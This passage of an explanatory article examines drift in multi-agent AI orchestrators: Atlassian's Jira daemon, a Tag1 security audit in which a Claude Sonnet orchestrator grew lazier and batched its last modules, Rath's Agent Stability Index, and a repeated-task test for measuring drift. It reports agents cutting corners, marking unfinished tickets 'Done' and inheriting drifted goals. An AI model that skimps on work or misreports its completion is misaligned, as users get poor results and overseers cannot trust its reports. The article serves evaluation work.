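3. It marks each of these "In Progress", so that no later cycle starts it again.
4. It hands each ticket to an agent.

The agent then calls a specialist and gives it only the ticket's description and the conditions for accepting the work. When the specialist finishes, it posts its changes on the ticket and marks the ticket "Done". The next cycle picks up any ticket that this has unblocked.

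For the online shop's delivery page, the board might have three tickets: correct the delivery times, test the links and publish the page. Publishing depends on the other two. In the first cycle, the daemon starts the corrections and the link test together. If only the link test is "Done" by the second cycle, the daemon starts nothing. Its rule doesn't let it skip the corrections or start publishing because the delivery times look fine.

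The models still do all the work that needs judgement, such as design, programming and review. Atlassian also kept an orchestrator agent for whatever the daemon doesn't cover, and recommends that a person stay involved.

The daemon rereads the plan in every cycle, so this design is very good at preventing what *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (August 2026) calls commitment drift, in which the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts. It does not prevent what the paper calls binding drift, in which the goal and the thing it concerns are both in the context but the model loses the connection between them. For example, an agent could still open the right ticket and correct the wrong page.

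The daemon also depends on what the agents write on the board. If `policy-checker` marks its ticket "Done" without opening the courier contract, the daemon will publish the page with the wrong delivery time. If an agent crashes during a job, its ticket stays "In Progress", so the rule above will never select it. A builder would need to add a time limit after which such tickets return to "To Do".

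Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a similar design, the "Ralph loop", that checks the work before updating the list. A plain script picks the next unfinished task, builds a prompt, calls the agent and runs tests, and only then records whether the task is done, failed or blocked.

Atlassian reports no measurements of drift, errors or cost from before or after the change. Elsewhere it reports that another system, in which a daily program creates tickets for agents that remove outdated settings, produced more than 500 merged code changes in 70 days, or about seven a day. This shows that the system can do useful work, but not that its agents drift less. Atlassian also has a commercial interest, since it plans to make Jira the place where developers organise the work of agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian evolves Jira into an orchestration hub for developers and AI agents* (2026).

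### An audit that got lazier

In *How to deal with AI Agents that Phone It In*, published by the web consultancy Tag1 in December 2025, the engineer Scott Hadfield gives a more concrete example of an orchestrator going wrong. The task was a security audit of 25 modules for Drupal, a system for building websites. One agent running on Claude Sonnet searched for modules and called a second agent to audit each one.

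The first few audits were solid. Later ones took shortcuts and relied on guesses about what a module did. After 18 modules, the model wrote that six were left and that it would batch them into one audit. That adds up to 24 modules, so it may also have miscounted. The batched audit was poor and far less thorough than an audit of a single module.

Hadfield first suspected that Anthropic was throttling heavy users on flat-rate plans. He then settled on an explanation he calls planner fatigue, in which the model had to both finish the list and audit the code, and audited the code less thoroughly to reach the end of the list. His remedy was a short script that goes through the folders and calls the same audit agent separately for each module.

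The audit agent stayed the same, so its specification was evidently not enough to keep the later audits thorough. But the script both removed the goal of finishing the list and gave each audit a context without the earlier audits, which Hadfield recognises may also have affected the results. Giving one long-running agent a single module at a time, without mentioning how many remain, would separate the two effects. Hadfield also didn't count missed or invented flaws.

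His diagnosis matches the definition of goal drift in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. In the paper's multi-agent example, a verifier whose role is to accept only answers beyond doubt may reject results that already meet the user's needs. Because the verifier is following its role closely, a more emphatic specification could make the problem worse.

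Hadfield prefers scripts for audits and other repeatable jobs with limits on time or tokens, and prefers a model when nobody knows the next step in advance, as in research. The delivery page needs three known steps in a known order, while a question about chip shortages may need a search that nobody could have planned.

### The numbers in *Agent Drift*

Neither Atlassian nor Tag1 measured drift, so people looking for figures may turn to Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, who offers plenty. Rath, an independent researcher, distinguishes three kinds:

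- Semantic drift is a gradual departure from the original intent. A financial agent might move from stressing risks to stressing opportunities without any instruction to do so.
- Coordination drift is a breakdown in how agents work together, as when an orchestrator increasingly favours one subagent and overloads it.
- Behavioural drift is the appearance of new habits. An agent might start storing its intermediate results in the conversation instead of in the memory tool meant for them.

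To measure all three, Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index made up of 12 measures in four groups.

| Group | Weight | What it compares over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of outputs, steps of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, the values given to them |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handoff, role adherence |
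| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, human interventions |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by its weight and adds the results. If the group averages are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, in the order of the table, the index is:

```text
0.30 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.765
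```

Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

An average of 12 measures can hide a serious failure in one of them. Role adherence makes up a third of a group with a weight of 0.25. If it fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the index would still be about 0.92, so Rath's alarm would not go off even if every agent ignored its role.

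Role adherence is measured as the mutual information between agents and types of task, or how well an agent's identity predicts the work it does. This measure would not change if `policy-checker` and `link-tester` swapped jobs completely, because each would still do one predictable kind of work. The role clarity score from the ChatDev research would at least fall after such a swap.

All of Rath's results come from 847 simulated workflows, modelled on the assumed behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method section describes the workflows as simulated and the months they cover as equivalent timeframes. The limitations section, however, sounds like it describes a study of working systems, because it refers to "our data" from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months.

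In the simulation, systems with drift completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions. The comparison is partly circular, because human interventions are one of the 12 measures used to classify a system as drifting. The very small p-values indicate that the difference between the simulated groups is unlikely to be chance, but not that real agents behave like the simulated ones. A researcher can also make the p-values smaller by running the simulation more often.

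Some of the figures also conflict, if they all describe the same workflows. Rath reports that the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Those two stretches alone add up to a fall of 0.54. Yet the group that declined fastest lost only 46% over 500 interactions, and a weighted average can't fall by a larger share than its fastest-falling part.

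Rath proposes three remedies and simulated each for 200 interactions.

| Remedy | How it works | Index after 200 interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.67 |
| Memory consolidation | An agent regularly summarises recent history and removes what is no longer relevant | 0.81 |
| Drift-aware routing | The orchestrator prefers stable agents, clears the context of drifting ones and restarts them from their original prompts | 0.84 |
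| Behavioural anchoring | The prompt gains examples of the agent's early behaviour, and more of them as drift increases | 0.86 |
| All three | | 0.89 |

The ranking depends on what Rath assumed, so it gives a builder little reason to choose one remedy over another. Anchoring could do harm if the early behaviour was poor. Claudius, for example, would have gone on giving discounts if it had been anchored to its first weeks in the shop.

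*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) is better evidence because it tested actual language models, though in a simulated stock market. The agents had to maximise profits for an invented hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from a history in which a weaker agent had drifted, they often continued the drift. This supports clearing the context of an agent that has drifted. It also suggests that builders should be careful about giving a better model the full history of the orchestrator it replaces.

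### Measuring drift with a fixed set of tasks

A builder can check whether an orchestrator is drifting without a 12-part index by giving the system the same tasks at regular intervals and comparing the results with those of the first day. This also avoids reading everything the agents write, which Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes as unsustainable even for a small network of vending machines.

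Suppose the owner of the online shop prepares 40 tasks with known answers. For each one, the owner writes down which subagent should do it and which actions that subagent should leave to others. On day 1, the system does every task five times, for 200 runs. On day 60, the owner repeats this with two copies of the system. The live copy has the history and notes the real system has built up, while the fresh copy starts as the system did on day 1. The owner deletes both copies afterwards so that the test doesn't affect the real system.

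The results might look like this, in runs out of 200:

| Measure | Day 1 | Day 60, live copy | Day 60, fresh copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The orchestrator chose the right subagent | 188 | 168 | 187 |
| No agent overstepped its role | 190 | 176 | 189 |
| The final answer was correct | 180 | 166 | 179 |

The live copy got worse on all three measures and the fresh copy hardly changed, so its accumulated history is the likely cause. If both had declined, the owner would look first for a change in the model or the software around it.

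Correct routing fell ten percentage points, from 94% to 84%. With 200 runs each time, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the drop is probably more than chance. That margin is only a rough guide, because repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Accuracy fell seven points, with a margin of nearly seven, so that drop is much less certain.

Splitting the answers by routing shows where the trouble lies:

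| Runs | Day 1, correct answers | Day 60, live copy, correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right subagent | 177 of 188 (94%) | 158 of 168 (94%) |
| Wrong subagent | 3 of 12 (25%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

Accuracy fell because the orchestrator sent more tasks to the wrong subagent. The subagents did as well as before when they received the right tasks, so rewriting their instructions probably wouldn't help. The owner could restart the orchestrator with a clean context, or move the routing of common tasks into code.

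Someone should label the oversteps without knowing which day a trace comes from. Otherwise the labeller may become stricter or more lenient over the two months, and the system will seem to drift when it hasn't.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents whose results vary from run to run, gives a formula for the number of runs needed at each date to detect a fall in the success rate:

```text
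runs = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²
```

Here p is the average of the two success rates, d is the fall the owner wants to detect, and z₁ and z₂ set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed fall. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 6.18. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes 158 runs at each date, and a fall from 90% to 85% takes 541. With 200 runs, the owner would often miss the smaller fall.

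Comparing routing as well as answers is useful because an agent's behaviour can change before its success rate does. For example, an orchestrator might start calling two subagents for every task and still give correct answers, but at twice the cost.

This test measures drift, but it doesn't show whether the specifications reduce it. To find out, the owner would also need to run a version with neutral instructions from day 1, on the same customers' requests. If correct routing fell from 94% to 76% in that version, but only to 84% with the full instructions, the wording would seem to have prevented eight points of drift. But with 200 runs per test, the margin of error on that difference would be about nine points, so even an effect this large could be due to chance.

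More runs would reduce that margin, but they would all start from the same two histories. One persuasive customer in the second week could make either system drift for the rest of the test. To learn whether the specifications make a difference in general, the owner would need several independent copies of each version, each with its own two months of orders and complaints.
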